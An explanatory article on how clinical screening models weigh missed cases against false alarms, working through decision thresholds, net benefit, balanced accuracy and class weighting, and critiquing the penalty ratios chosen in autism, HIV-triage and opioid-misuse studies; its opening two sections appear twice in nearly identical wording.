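# How Clinical Screening Models Weight Missed Cases Against False Alarms

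## How a penalty for missed cases works

Medical screening tests people who have not been diagnosed with a condition to find those who need a closer look. For a long time, screens relied on one measurement or the total score of a questionnaire. Many newer screens use a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a person has the condition from their records, answers or images. Someone then has to choose the probability above which the clinic acts, whether with a phone call, a scan, a biopsy or a course of drugs.

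No screen is perfect, so there are four possible outcomes. A person with the condition is a true positive if the screen flags them and a missed case, or false negative, if it does not. A person without the condition is a false alarm, or false positive, if the screen flags them and a true negative if it does not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screen flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the screen does not flag. Prevalence, written p, is the share of the whole screened population that has the condition.

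Sensitivity is measured only among ill people and specificity only among healthy people, so neither depends on how common the condition is. But the share of flagged people who are ill falls as the condition becomes rarer. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) held both rates fixed and lowered prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, and that share fell from 89% to under 1%. At low prevalence, even a good screen produces mostly false alarms, and whether it is worth running depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

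The cost ratio, R, is the harm of one missed case divided by the harm of one false alarm. It is also the number of extra false alarms worth accepting to find one more case. In *Tailored Bayes*, Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021) define the harm of a missed case as the difference in value between treating an ill person and failing to treat them, and the harm of a false alarm as the difference between leaving a healthy person alone and treating them needlessly. If treatment would have prevented only half the damage of a disease, only that half counts toward the harm of a missed case. It is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines by mistake. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) found this error in the official cost table of a widely used dataset on bank loans.

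### From the ratio to a cut-off

Take one false alarm as the unit of harm. A missed case then costs R units, and the expected cost of a screen, per person, is

(false alarms + R × missed cases) ÷ number of people screened

or, in terms of rates, (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) + R × p × (1 − sensitivity).

The same bookkeeping works for a single patient. Suppose the probability that she has the condition is q. Flagging her costs one unit if she is healthy, so 1 − q on average. Leaving her alone costs R units if she is ill, so R × q on average. Flagging is cheaper when R × q exceeds 1 − q, which rearranges to

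q > 1 ÷ (1 + R).

The decision threshold is the risk above which a clinic should flag a patient. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%; if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The same rule applies in the rarer situation where false alarms are the worse error.

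## How a penalty for missed cases works

Medical screening is the search for a condition among people who have not been diagnosed with it, to sort those who need a closer look from those who do not. For a long time, screens used one measurement or the total score of a questionnaire. Many newer screens use a statistical or machine-learning model, which estimates the probability that a person has the condition based on their records, answers or images. Somebody then has to pick the probability above which the clinic acts, whether with a phone call, a scan, a biopsy or a course of drugs.

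No screen is perfect, so each person screened has one of four outcomes. A person with the condition is a true positive if the screen flags them and a missed case, or false negative, if it does not. A person without the condition is a false alarm, or false positive, if the screen flags them and a true negative if it does not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screen flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the screen does not flag. Prevalence, written p, is the share of people screened who have the condition.

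Sensitivity is measured only on people who are ill and specificity only on people who are healthy, so neither depends on how common the condition is. But as the condition becomes rarer, a smaller share of the people flagged have it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held both rates fixed and lowered prevalence from 50% to 0.1%; the share of flagged people who had the condition fell from 89% to under 1%. At low prevalence, even a good screen produces mostly false alarms, and whether it is worth running depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

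The cost ratio, R, is the harm of one missed case divided by the harm of one false alarm. It is also the number of extra false alarms worth accepting to find one more case. Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021), in *Tailored Bayes*, define the harm of a missed case as the gap in value between treating an ill person and not treating them, and the harm of a false alarm as the gap between leaving a healthy person alone and treating them needlessly. If treatment would have prevented only half the damage of a disease, only that half counts toward the harm of a missed case. Measuring costs from different baselines is an easy mistake to make, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found it in the cost table published with a well-known dataset on bank loans.

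### From the ratio to a cut-off

Take one false alarm as the unit of harm. A missed case then costs R units, and the expected cost of a screen, per person, is

(false alarms + R × missed cases) ÷ number of people screened

or, in terms of rates, (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) + R × p × (1 − sensitivity).

The same bookkeeping works for a single patient. Suppose the probability that she has the condition is q. Flagging her costs one unit if she is healthy, so 1 − q on average. Leaving her alone costs R units if she is ill, so R × q on average. Flagging is cheaper when R × q exceeds 1 − q, which rearranges to

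q > 1 ÷ (1 + R).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag anyone whose risk is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the clinic should flag anyone above 1%. The rule also applies in the less common situation where false alarms are the worse error. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, which makes the threshold 80%. Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s by asking at what probability of disease a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating, as *The threshold model revisited* recounts.

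This reasoning assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among people given a 10% risk, for instance, about one in ten should have the condition. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a prostate cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. The ranking of the men stays the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told 4% and skips the biopsy. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives everyone the prevalence as their risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell two patients apart. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a single fixed threshold requires less than full calibration, because the model only has to put people on the correct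 side of that threshold.

### Two models and two baselines

In a group of 10,000 people where 1% have the condition, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. Model A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. For Model B, both are 90%. Both models give a yes or no answer. Any model must also be compared with two policies that need no model, flagging everyone and flagging no one. The penalties below are totals for all 10,000 people, in units of one false alarm.

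| | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost if R = 1 | Cost if R = 10 | Cost if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 495 | 515 | 695 | 2,495 |
| Model B | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 1,990 |
| Flag no one | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Model B finds 10 more cases than model A at the price of 495 more false alarms, or 49.5 for each extra case. B is therefore cheaper only if R exceeds 49.5. For any two models of this kind the crossover ratio is

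((1 − p) ÷ p) × (specificity given up ÷ sensitivity gained),

here 99 × (0.05 ÷ 0.10). Prevalence enters directly. At 5% prevalence, with 500 people ill, B finds 50 more cases and raises 475 more false alarms, and the crossover falls to 9.5. A clinic that puts a missed case at 20 false alarms should choose A for the first population and B for the second, though neither the models nor the harms have changed.

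A model is worth using only when its penalty is lower than that of both baselines, flagging no one and flagging everyone. At 1% prevalence, flagging no one has the lowest total penalty when R is below about 6.2, model A from there to 49.5, model B from 49.5 to 891, and flagging everyone above 891. The lower limit follows from the make-up of the group model A flags. Of those 575 people, 80 (13.9%) are ill, so if the threshold for acting is higher than 13.9%, the flagged group as a whole is not worth acting on. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses this link between the make-up of the flagged group and the baselines to make such comparisons easier for clinicians to read.

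Ordinary accuracy, the share of people a screen classifies correctly, corresponds to R = 1. By that measure, the best policy in the table is to flag no one, which classifies 99% of people correctly, compared with 94.9% for model A and 90% for model B.

### Net benefit

Expected cost counts in false alarms. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, counts in cases found:

net benefit = (true positives − false alarms ÷ R) ÷ number of people screened.

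Since R fixes the threshold t, many authors write the weight on false alarms as t ÷ (1 − t), which equals 1 ÷ R. Vickers and colleagues compare this weight to an exchange rate, because a trader who earns in dollars and spends in euros has to convert before working out a profit. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero, and the highest possible net benefit is the prevalence.

At R = 100, model A has a net benefit of 0.0075 and model B 0.0080. The difference of 0.0005 is equivalent to finding five more of the 100 cases in every 10,000 people without any extra false alarms. Net benefit equals prevalence minus expected cost divided by R, so the two measures rank models the same way when they are calculated on the same people, with the same R and the same flags.

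*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm (R = 9). Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at that threshold correctly flagged 414, missed 20 and raised 164 false alarms. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery. This small gain is equivalent to finding about 1.4 extra cases per 100 women.

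Expected cost at the same 10% cut-off is 0.38 per woman. However, analysts usually search for the cut-off that minimises expected cost instead of deriving it from R, and that search gave a cost of 0.35 at a cut-off of 6%. The most likely reason for the difference is poor calibration. These women had 23% more malignancies than the model predicted, so a predicted risk of 6% corresponded to a considerably higher actual risk. Searching for the best cut-off hides poor calibration, whereas net benefit at the fixed threshold is lower when calibration is poor.

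### The ratio inside balanced accuracy and Youden's index

Researchers who distrust plain accuracy often use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, or Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The two measures always rank models in the same order. Neither formula contains R or p, and Youden wrote in 1950 that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives".

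A little algebra gives a different answer. To maximise sensitivity plus specificity is to minimise the sum of the two error rates,

missed cases ÷ (n × p) + false alarms ÷ (n × (1 − p)),

where n is the number of people. Multiplying through by n × (1 − p) does not alter which model comes out lowest, and leaves

false alarms + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × missed cases.

Balanced accuracy ranks models as the expected-cost formula does when R = (1 − p) ÷ p, the class-balancing weight. This R is 99 at 1% prevalence and 19 at 5%, and the two errors count equally only at 50%. At this R, flagging everyone and flagging no one have the same expected cost, and the matching threshold equals the prevalence. In the example above, balanced accuracy is 0.90 for model B and 0.875 for model A at either prevalence. It therefore favors B for the clinic with R = 20 even at 1% prevalence, where A has a much lower expected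 cost (895 against 1,190).

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proved the result in a slightly different notation. At 25% prevalence, the index gives one missed case the same weight as three false alarms. At 75% prevalence, it gives one false alarm the same weight as three missed cases, even for the same test. Smits doubts that anyone's values change this way. An oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung tumour worse in a woman than in a man just because fewer women have lung cancer. Smits concedes that where a condition is rare and a flag leads only to a doctor's visit, a heavy penalty on missed cases may be about right. The index is then adequate, but its users should check that the penalty suits their case.

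### Training, threshold and score

A cost ratio, R, can be applied at three stages. Developers can use it during training by counting errors on ill people R times as much as errors on others. A clinic can leave the model unchanged and move the threshold to 1 ÷ (1 + R). Or an evaluator can use it only in the score that ranks finished models.

For a yes-or-no decision, weighting the classes and moving the threshold are in principle the same operation, as *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) shows in two lines of algebra. Weighted training inflates the probabilities. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give the formula, which for two classes turns a true risk q into

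R × q ÷ (R × q + 1 − q).

With R = 9, a person whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 50%. A 50% threshold on the weighted model therefore flags the same people as a 10% threshold on an unweighted model. If a developer trains with R = 9 and the clinic also sets its threshold at 10% because R = 9, they apply the ratio twice. A prediction of 10% from the weighted model corresponds to a true risk of about 1.2%, so the clinic is acting as if a missed case were as bad as 81 (9 × 9) false alarms.

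The weight used in training is often the class-balancing one, and the people who set the threshold may not know it is there. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of balancing on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or neighbouring tumours, a fifth of them malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or creating synthetic ones. Balancing did not help the models tell malignant tumours from benign ones, but it inflated the predicted risks by roughly the amount the formula gives for a weight of 4.2, the ratio of benign to malignant tumours in the training data. At thresholds of 30% and above, their net benefit fell below zero, which is worse than referring nobody. Lowering the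 cut-off from 50% to the prevalence, without balancing the data, raised sensitivity by the same amount as balancing did.

Elkan had already recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards, and newer evidence mostly agrees. Autor and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, and compared them with networks trained without weights whose predictions they adjusted afterwards using the formula above. The adjusted networks did about 7% better on the weighted objective. The researchers argue that a heavy weight pushes predictions closer together. At 99 to 1, true risks of 10% and 50% become 92% and 99%, and training rewards the network very little for learning to separate them. The advantage was smaller on the final classifications and disappeared for two of the four chest conditions.

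Moving the threshold is optimal if the probabilities are right, but Karapanagiotis and colleagues argue that in practice they often are not. Their method gives more weight in training to people whose estimated risk is near the threshold, and it improved on standard models in cardiac surgery and breast cancer data. The weights depend on how close a person's estimated risk is to the threshold, not on whether the person is ill, so using the threshold afterwards does not count the harm twice.

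Using R in both the threshold and the score is not double counting, because the threshold decides whom to flag and the score adds up the harm from those decisions. Both should use the same number, and mixing ratios can give confusing results. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the calibration of ADNEX, its probabilities improved but its accuracy at the 10% threshold got markedly worse, because accuracy uses a ratio of 1 and the 10% threshold uses a ratio of 9.

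### Where the ratio comes from

The developers of a model or benchmark choose an author-set weight without a formal procedure. An elicited weight comes from asking clinicians, patients or others in a structured way. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting between 19 and 1.5 false alarms per case. A computed weight comes from data on what happens to people after each kind of error. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of its takers an equally serious side effect, so treatment does more good than harm above a risk of 10%, and R is 9. An inferred weight is worked out from existing decisions. Doctors who already biopsy at a 10% risk, for instance, are acting on a ratio of 9 even if they have never stated it. The class-balancing weight is (1 − p)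 ÷ p. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, despite repeated attempts.

"Statistical approximation" can describe computed, inferred and class-balancing weights, since all of them can be set without asking anyone how bad each error is. They have little else in common. A computed weight is based on evidence about harm, though somebody still has to decide which outcomes to count. An inferred weight reflects clinicians' judgement indirectly, including their habits and their fear of lawsuits. A class-balancing weight contains no information about harm, though it can look like a clinical judgement. Autor and colleagues note that their 99 to 1 weighting could reflect how serious it is to miss pneumonia or merely how rare pneumonia is in their data. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, include the class-balancing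 ratio among those they test, as a rule of thumb for the relative harm of the two errors. For ovarian tumours, this ratio is 4.2 in the premenopausal training data and 1.06 among the 894 women in the ADNEX study, while the threshold that experts recommend for surgery implies a ratio of 9.

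## Autism questionnaires: a five-to-one penalty chosen by the authors

In *ASD-Bench* (May 2026), Singh, Shaikh and colleagues chose the penalty ratio for autism screening themselves. They counted a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, built a score around that ratio and ranked 17 models by that score.

### The records and their labels

The data are 4,068 copies of the AQ-10, a ten-question form about social habits and routines, completed through an app called ASDTest. A score of six or more suggests elevated autistic traits. The benchmark has separate results for 2,514 children aged 1 to 11, 818 adolescents aged 12 to 16, and 736 adults. The 17 entries were default and tuned versions of eight kinds of model, from logistic regression to transformers, plus TabPFN, a network pre-trained on synthetic tables that makes predictions on new data without further training.

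The labels come from the questionnaire, and no clinician confirmed them. A "missed case" in this benchmark is therefore someone who scores positive on the questionnaire but whom the model classifies as negative, which is different from an autistic child who goes without help. A clinic that already has the ten answers could add them up instead of using a model. Logistic regression, which can represent such a sum exactly, classified every adult in the test set correctly.

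The models did worse on the younger groups, with a best F1 (a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are true positives) of 0.915 for children and 0.837 for adolescents, against 1.000 for adults. Singh and colleagues suggest that adolescents learn to mask social difficulties. The gap may instead come from the labels. If one cut-off on the ten answers had produced all the labels, logistic regression should have found it for children as easily as it did for adults, so the labels for the younger groups probably don't follow a single rule.

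### How the penalty works

The score is called the Heuristic Aggregate Penalty, and lower is better. It uses five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth and repeating until each part has had its turn. For each fold,

cost = (10 × missed cases + 2 × false alarms) ÷ people in the fold.

A model that misses 30 children and raises 11 false alarms in a fold of 400 has a cost of 322 ÷ 400, or 0.805. The final score is

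penalty = mean of the five costs + λ × variance of the five costs,

with λ set to 1. The variance term is there to count against models whose performance is erratic.

Singh and colleagues give a statistical argument for λ = 1. For each value of λ, they divide the average gap between two models' penalties by the standard deviation of all the penalties. They call this a signal-to-noise ratio and look for the λ that makes it largest. At λ = 1, the ratio is 98.6% to 99.4% of its maximum.

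This test is weaker than it sounds, and it does not concern patients. The numerator and denominator both measure how spread out the models are, so neither is noise in the usual sense. The fraction is largest when the scores are evenly spaced, and a bell-shaped set of scores comes within a few per cent of that maximum, so many other values of λ would probably pass the same test.

The paper calls λ = 1 "unit-consistent" because the mean and the variance share a cost scale, but the variance is in squared units. Changing the weights from 10 and 2 to 5 and 1 would keep the five-to-one ratio but halve the mean and cut the variance to a quarter. The ranking can therefore depend on the size of the weights as well as their ratio.

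In practice the variance term is small. With about 400 children or 130 adolescents in a fold, chance alone would give a variance of roughly 0.02 for children and 0.1 for adolescents, a few per cent of their scores. Because the folds are random subsets of one app's records, the term mostly measures chance variation rather than the inconsistency between sites that the authors want it to detect.

The paper calls its five-to-one ratio "conservative relative to the cost effectiveness" but gives no cost-effectiveness figure or other calculation to support it. It argues that a missed case deprives a child of early intervention, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary referral. That is a fair reason to think the ratio should be above 1, but it doesn't favour 5 over 3 or 50.

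Finding a better number would be hard because the harm of a missed case depends on how much early intervention helps and on how soon someone would have noticed the child anyway. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening all young children for autism, partly because there was little data on what happens to children who screen negative. Researchers would have to follow those children to learn how much harm a missed case does.

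### The sweep from 1 to 20

The main defence of five to one is that the choice hardly matters. Singh and colleagues varied the ratio from 1 to 20 and used Kendall's W to measure how well the resulting rankings of the 17 models agreed. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) explains that W is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. W was 0.995 for adolescents, 0.996 for children and 1.000 for adults. Singh and colleagues conclude that a clinic can change the ratio to suit its setting "without changing which models come out ahead".

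The adult figure follows almost automatically, because 12 of the 17 models made no errors on adults in any fold, and a model with no errors has a penalty of zero at every ratio.

For the other two groups, W is a poor guide to whether the top model changed. If the top two models swapped places halfway through the sweep and the other 15 never moved, W would be 0.999, which is higher than the values for children and adolescents. The rankings were similar overall, but the top model could still have changed with a W of 0.995.

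The defence also weakens the case for the penalty. At a ratio of 1, the mean cost is twice the error rate, so if the ranking at 1 is nearly the same as at 5 and 20, ranking by accuracy would have given nearly the same list. The authors introduced the penalty because accuracy and F1 treat the two errors alike, but by their own evidence the unequal weights change the ranking very little on these data.

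The sweep's results depend heavily on whether the authors chose new decision thresholds for each ratio. If they kept each model's flags fixed, its missed cases and false alarms stayed the same, and the sweep only reweighted those two numbers. Weak models tend to have more of both errors, so the order would naturally be stable. A clinic that considered a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm would lower its threshold to about 5%, and the models could then compare quite differently. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the sweep, but the posted version ends at the reference list and the authors have not yet released their code, so readers cannot check whether the thresholds changed.

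A perfectly stable ranking would show that the models can be ranked without knowing the right ratio, not that five to one is right. A clinic would still need the ratio to set a threshold and to decide whether to screen at all. Singh and colleagues quote a World Health Organization figure of one autistic person in 127. At that prevalence, if a missed case counts five times as much as a false alarm, a screen with 90% sensitivity does better than flagging no one only if its specificity is above 96.4%. If a missed case counts 20 times as much, a specificity of 85.8% is enough. The 17 models could rank in the same order at both ratios even if screening were worthwhile at only one of them.

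Other researchers have used sweeps in the same way. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), on a dataset for studying how people explain events, calculates a score by averaging several dimensions with equal weights. It tried 200 random sets of weights, found rank correlations above 0.93 with the original order, and called equal weighting a "reliable, interpretable default". *Strength Is Not Value* (2026), on finding errors in databases, is more careful. It varies the cost ratio from 0.1 to 10 and explicitly presents this as a sensitivity analysis, not an estimate of real costs. It uses the sweep to show that its main finding, that a popular way of choosing rules often picks a costly one, does not depend on the default ratio of 1, and a sweep is good evidence for that sort of claim.

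### What flagging everyone would score

The benchmark has no baselines, but they are easy to add. For example, flagging everyone misses nobody and produces one false alarm for each person with a negative label. The penalty is then 2 × (1 − p), where p is the share of people with a positive label. It barely varies between folds because they all have nearly the same mix of labels.

| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
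|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a positive label | about 60% | about 53% | about 26% |
| Best model | 0.803 | 2.073 | 0.000 |
| Worst model | 1.057 | 2.540 | 0.075 |
| Flag everyone | about 0.80 | about 0.94 | about 1.48 |
| Flag no one | about 6.0 | about 5.3 | about 2.6 |

For children, the best of the 17 models ties with a policy that needs no model. For adolescents, flagging everyone has less than half the penalty of the best model. The models do better only for adults, but that test set has just 148 people, and the authors doubt that the perfect scores mean much.

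Compared with flagging everyone, each unflagged person with a positive label adds 10 to a model's total penalty, and each unflagged person with a negative label subtracts 2. The model therefore has a lower penalty than flagging everyone if fewer than one in six of the people it leaves unflagged have a positive label. One in six is also the decision threshold for a ratio of 5. The best model for children has almost exactly the same penalty as flagging everyone. For adolescents, if the best model left half of them unflagged, about a third of that half would have needed positive labels to produce a penalty of 2.073.

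A well-calibrated model with its threshold at 16.7% should not do worse than flagging everyone, apart from bad luck in a small sample, because it leaves people unflagged only when their risk is below one in six. The most likely explanation for a worse result is that the models used the usual threshold of 50%, which is right when missed cases and false alarms carry the same penalty. At 50%, a model does not flag an adolescent with a 40% chance of a positive label, although under the authors' weights the average penalty is 4 for not flagging that adolescent and 1.2 for flagging them.

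The cross-validated penalty also fits poorly with the main results for adolescents. TabPFN had an F1 of 0.837 on the held-out test set. With 53% positives, that F1 implies a penalty between 0.4 and 1.5, depending on the mix of errors, so the model did much better on the test set than in the five folds. It may even have beaten the flag-everyone policy there, although it did not beat that policy according to the penalty the authors chose to report.

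The missing baseline affects the sweep too. Compared with flagging everyone, the best models for adolescents avoid at most about 2.5 false alarms for each case they miss. If each model's flags stayed the same as the ratio changed, flagging everyone would therefore beat all 17 models at any ratio above about 2.5 for adolescents and above 5 for children. Those ratios make up most of the range from 1 to 20, and Kendall's W could not show this because the ranking left out the baseline.

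Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, chose the same ratio and did set the threshold to match. They studied when a doctor should stop ordering tests and act. For breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, they counted a missed case as five false alarms and flagged anyone with a risk above one in six. With a false alarm counted as 1, their best diabetes model had an average penalty of 0.437, against 0.651 for flagging everyone. For heart disease the figures were 0.416 and 0.541.

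The diabetes model had an AUC of only 0.839, compared with 0.900 for TabPFN on the adolescents. AUC is the chance that a random person with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a random person without it. So the autism models probably failed to beat the baseline because of their cut-offs, not because their predictions were poor.

Foo and Chang chose their own ratio, as the autism researchers did. They weighted a missed death in intensive care 10 times as heavily as a false alarm because they considered missing a death worse than escalating care needlessly. They present their results as examples of how conclusions depend on this trade-off.

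### Whether poor calibration raises the penalty

Singh and colleagues say the penalty picks up poor calibration. They attribute TabPFN's first place in the results for children to its superior calibration. They say AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, came 14th because its poor calibration inflated the variance term.

But the formula contains only counts of missed cases and false alarms, so poor calibration matters only if it moves people across the cut-off.

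Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On adults, AdaBoost's was about 0.30, by far the worst in the benchmark, yet both versions of AdaBoost had a penalty of exactly zero. On children, the default AdaBoost ranked slightly better on the penalty than on F1, where it was 16th of 17. TabPFN ranked first on the penalty for children. The authors place it seventh on F1, which makes the difference between the two rankings look large, but it is third in their table of F1 scores.

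Calibration would matter a lot if the threshold were 16.7%, to match the five-to-one ratio. AdaBoost classified every adult in the test set correctly, so a calibration error of 0.30 means its average confidence was only about 70%, and adults with a negative label were getting predicted risks of around 30%. Those risks cause no errors at a 50% cut-off, but at 16.7% the model would flag most of these adults, and its penalty would rise from zero towards 1.48, the penalty for flagging everyone.

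### How much authority the authors claim

In their limitations section, Singh and colleagues write that the weights are "statistically approximated rather than empirically elicited from domain experts", and that this limits the penalty's authority as a standard clinical measure. They plan to elicit weights formally from experts and to replace the fixed penalty with one that concentrates on cases the model confidently missed.

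The admission is welcome, but "statistically approximated" is too generous a description of the five-to-one ratio. The value of λ has a statistical argument behind it and the sweep is a statistical exercise, but the ratio itself is only asserted. The paper also recommends that future clinical benchmarks report the penalty alongside F1 and AUC, and suggests using it as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, which would train models directly against the ratio. Both uses would spread the ratio before any expert had looked at it.

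The penalty had little effect on the models they recommend. For general use with children, they chose a tuned version of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, although TabPFN had the lowest penalty. For adults, twelve models tied at a penalty of zero. For adolescents, they chose TabPFN, which tied for the lowest penalty but also had the best F1 and AUC.

### Other ratios that authors chose in 2026

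*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that reads hospital notes to find patients whom a doctor would suspect of having HIV. The system can clear a patient, flag them or defer to a doctor. The authors set the penalty at 1.0 for a missed case, 0.5 for a false alarm, 0.5 for deferring a patient who should have been flagged and 0.25 for deferring one who should have been cleared. They write that the harm of a missed diagnosis "far outweighs an unnecessary routine test", but they penalize a missed case only twice as heavily as a false alarm.

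They tested the weights in five scenarios, with ratios from 1 to 4, and their preferred architecture beat the alternative in all five. They did not run the scenarios on a comparison where their penalty favored the alternative. Their full method, which defers a patient if either of two checks fails, got 0.755 on their own score, where higher is better. A version with only one of the checks got 0.788. The confidence intervals overlap, and the authors kept the full method because it had a better F2 on the patients it did not defer. They call their score experimental and say that using it for riskier procedures such as biopsies would require health-economic validation.

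F2 is the most common author-set weight of all, though people who use it may not think of it as one. It belongs to a family of scores, F-beta, in which a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as beta squared, as *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) sets out. For F2, that makes 4 to 1. But true positives are also in the formula, so a missed case does extra damage by removing one of them. Ranking models by F2 is the same as ranking them by

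(false alarms + 4 × missed cases) ÷ true positives.

F2 actually treats one missed case as equal to 5 ÷ F2 − 1 false alarms. That is 4 for a perfect model, about 5 for a model with an F2 of 0.82, and 9 for one with an F2 of 0.5. The Spanish HIV models had an F2 of about 0.82 when they had to classify everyone, so that paper contains one score with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of about 5. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, recommends F2 where missing a diagnosis is "much more costly" than a false alarm. The 2 in F2 is a convention, and four to one may or may not be the right reading of that phrase.

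Large weights can also have little or no effect. In *Multi-Objective Composite Longitudinal Biomarker Scores for Improved Cancer Risk Assessment*, Sarkar, Kenney and colleagues (2026) combined repeated blood tests to detect lung cancer early. Users pick one of three goals (sensitivity, earlier detection or a mix), each with a fixed set of penalty weights. All three sets put a weight of 50 on falling short of the target specificity and a weight of 1 on sensitivity. Sarkar, Kenney and colleagues describe the penalty of 50 as "essentially inactive" because the method resets its threshold to meet the target for every candidate score.

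The number of cancers the test misses depends on the target specificity. On the held-out patients, the four-marker version found 48.5% of cancers when 95% of healthy blood samples had to test negative, and 24.2% when 99% did. Choosing between those targets means weighing missed cancers against false alarms. The authors report both results, with sensitivity at 95% specificity as the main one.

Some researchers don't choose a clinical trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *AdoDAS* (2026) describes a competition to detect depression, anxiety and stress in adolescents. In the track where teams predict the probability of each condition, the organisers rank them by F1 at a 50% cut-off. They say this allows consistent comparison but "is not a clinically selected operating point".

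Other papers base the penalty on prices. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on detecting an irregular heartbeat with a wearable device, puts a false alarm at $690 for confirmatory tests and a doctor's visit. For a missed case it uses three figures between $1,123 and $2,471, based on the cost of treating a stroke over one year. A missed case therefore counts 1.6 to 3.6 times as much as a false alarm. Readers can check where these numbers come from and dispute them. The most obvious objection is that a year of medical bills leaves out the disability a stroke can cause, and including it would raise the ratio.

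## Opioid misuse: how the ratio decides which model is best

The penalty ratio affects which opioid misuse model comes first, whereas Singh and colleagues argued that it hardly does so for autism models. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained three classifiers on answers to the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health from 2015 to 2019. They published each classifier's missed cases and false alarms, so readers can work out which is best at any ratio.

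The classifiers predict whether a person has ever misused a prescription painkiller, based on answers about topics such as alcohol and heroin use, age, marital status and depression. Of the 1,937 people in the test set, 226 (11.7%) had done so. The label covers both someone who misused a pill once ten years ago and someone who did it last week. Washton and Toma justify a heavy penalty on missed cases by the risk of addiction and fatal overdose, which is probably much higher for the second person.

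Two of the classifiers are cost-sensitive bagged trees, in which 150 decision trees vote, each trained on a random resample of the data. In training, a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. The untuned version flags people who score above 50%, and the tuned version lowers that cut-off to 33%. The two should have the same AUC, since the cut-off does not affect how people are ranked, but the reported values are 0.724 and 0.741, so the trees may differ slightly. The third classifier, RUSBoost, has an AUC of 0.738 and builds its trees one after another. For each tree, it randomly discards people without the condition until the two groups are the same size, and it gives more weight to people whom earlier trees got wrong.

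Washton and Toma say the 3:1 penalty reflects the priority of finding people who misuse opioids. They also list it among the settings they chose by grid search, from candidates of 1, 2, 3 and 5. The 3 used in training may therefore simply be the value that performed best on the validation data.

### The cheapest choice at each ratio

RUSBoost finds 21 more cases than the untuned trees but raises 51 more false alarms, so it is better when R is above 2.4. Repeating this calculation for each neighbouring pair of models, including the two baselines, gives the range of R over which each model is best.

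| | Missed cases | False alarms | Cheapest when R is | Matching decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 226 | 0 | below 1.4 | above 42% |
| Untuned trees | 139 | 119 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 29% to 42% |
| RUSBoost | 118 | 170 | 2.4 to 4.6 | 18% to 29% |
| Tuned trees | 110 | 207 | 4.6 to 13.7 | 7% to 18% |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 1,711 | above 13.7 | below 7% |

Washton and Toma count a missed case as three false alarms. At that ratio, RUSBoost has the lowest weighted error total, 524, compared with 536 for the untuned trees and 537 for the tuned ones. Washton and Toma report that the tuned trees become the best choice at a ratio of about 3, but that is only the point where they overtake the untuned trees.

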